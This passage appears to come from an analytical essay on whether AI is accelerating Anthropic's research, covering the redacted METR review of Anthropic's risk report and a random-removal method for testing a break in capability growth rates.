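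Anthropic removed from the public report a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

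*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document. If the true acceleration were 1.97 and the standard error 15%, about 46% of repeated measurements would be above 2, so the data could not show whether the true acceleration was above or below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

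### Random removal for a slope ratio

The check for a single growth rate needs several changes before an analyst can use it on a slope ratio:

1. Choose the form of the trend and the range of possible break dates before looking at any ratios.
2. Identify the benchmarks that span the break.
3. Remove a quarter of the pool at random, refit the capability scores and pick the frontier models again.
4. Check that enough spanning benchmarks and frontier models remain.
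5. Estimate the break again and record its date, the two growth rates, any jump between the lines and the slope ratio.
6. Repeat 1,000 times.
7. Correct the spread for the share removed and report the shares of draws above 1 and above 2.
8. Run the same procedure on simulated data with a constant growth rate.

A benchmark can count as spanning the break if it has at least five results between 10% and 90% from models on each side. The minimum is a matter of judgment, but the analyst should choose it in advance and use it for every possible break date.

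Suppose that 12 of 38 benchmarks span the break and the analyst requires at least 6 of them to remain. Randomly removing 10 benchmarks leaves too few about 0.5% of the time, while removing 19 does so 36% of the time. This is a reason to remove a quarter of the benchmarks instead of half. A draw that leaves too few doesn't give a meaningful ratio, so the analyst should exclude it from the interval and report how many draws were excluded.

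Each side of the break also needs a minimum number of frontier models, such as five. Otherwise, the fit may place the break just before the last two models and produce a huge ratio. For Anthropic's recent models, this minimum might exclude every possible break until more data arrive, in which case it is too early to test the claim this way.

If the break is estimated again in each draw, the results reflect the uncertainty about its date. If the dates cluster within a few months of April 2024, the data support a distinct change around then. If they scatter over two years, progress may have sped up gradually or not at all. For a claim about a particular date, such as October 2025, the analyst should repeat the check with the break fixed at that date. The difference between the spreads of the two sets of results shows how much uncertainty the search for a break adds.

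The correction for the share removed works on the logarithm of the ratio. For each draw, the analyst calculates

ln R* = ln R + √(r/d) × (ln R_i − ln R)

where R is the ratio from the full pool, R_i is the ratio from draw i, r is the number of benchmarks kept and d is the number removed. The corrected values R* give both the 95% interval and the shares above 1 and 2.

The correction can substantially change the share of draws above 1. Suppose the full-pool ratio is 1.95 and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.25 across draws that remove a quarter of the benchmarks. Before the correction, 99.6% of the draws are above 1 and 46% are above 2. After the correction, 94% are above 1 and 48% are above 2. The evidence for some acceleration remains fairly strong, but the data do not show whether the rate has doubled.

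Neither share is the probability that progress accelerated, because all the draws use the same models. If the newest frontier models happen to score too high on most benchmarks, nearly every draw will show a bend. The simulations in the last step show how often a constant growth rate would produce a ratio as high as the real one. In each simulation, the analyst replaces the frontier models' capabilities with values scattered around a straight line, generates scores for the same pairs of models and benchmarks as in the real data, and searches for the break again. If 30% of the simulations reach 1.95, an observed ratio of 1.95 is weak evidence of acceleration, even if 94% of the random draws are above 1.
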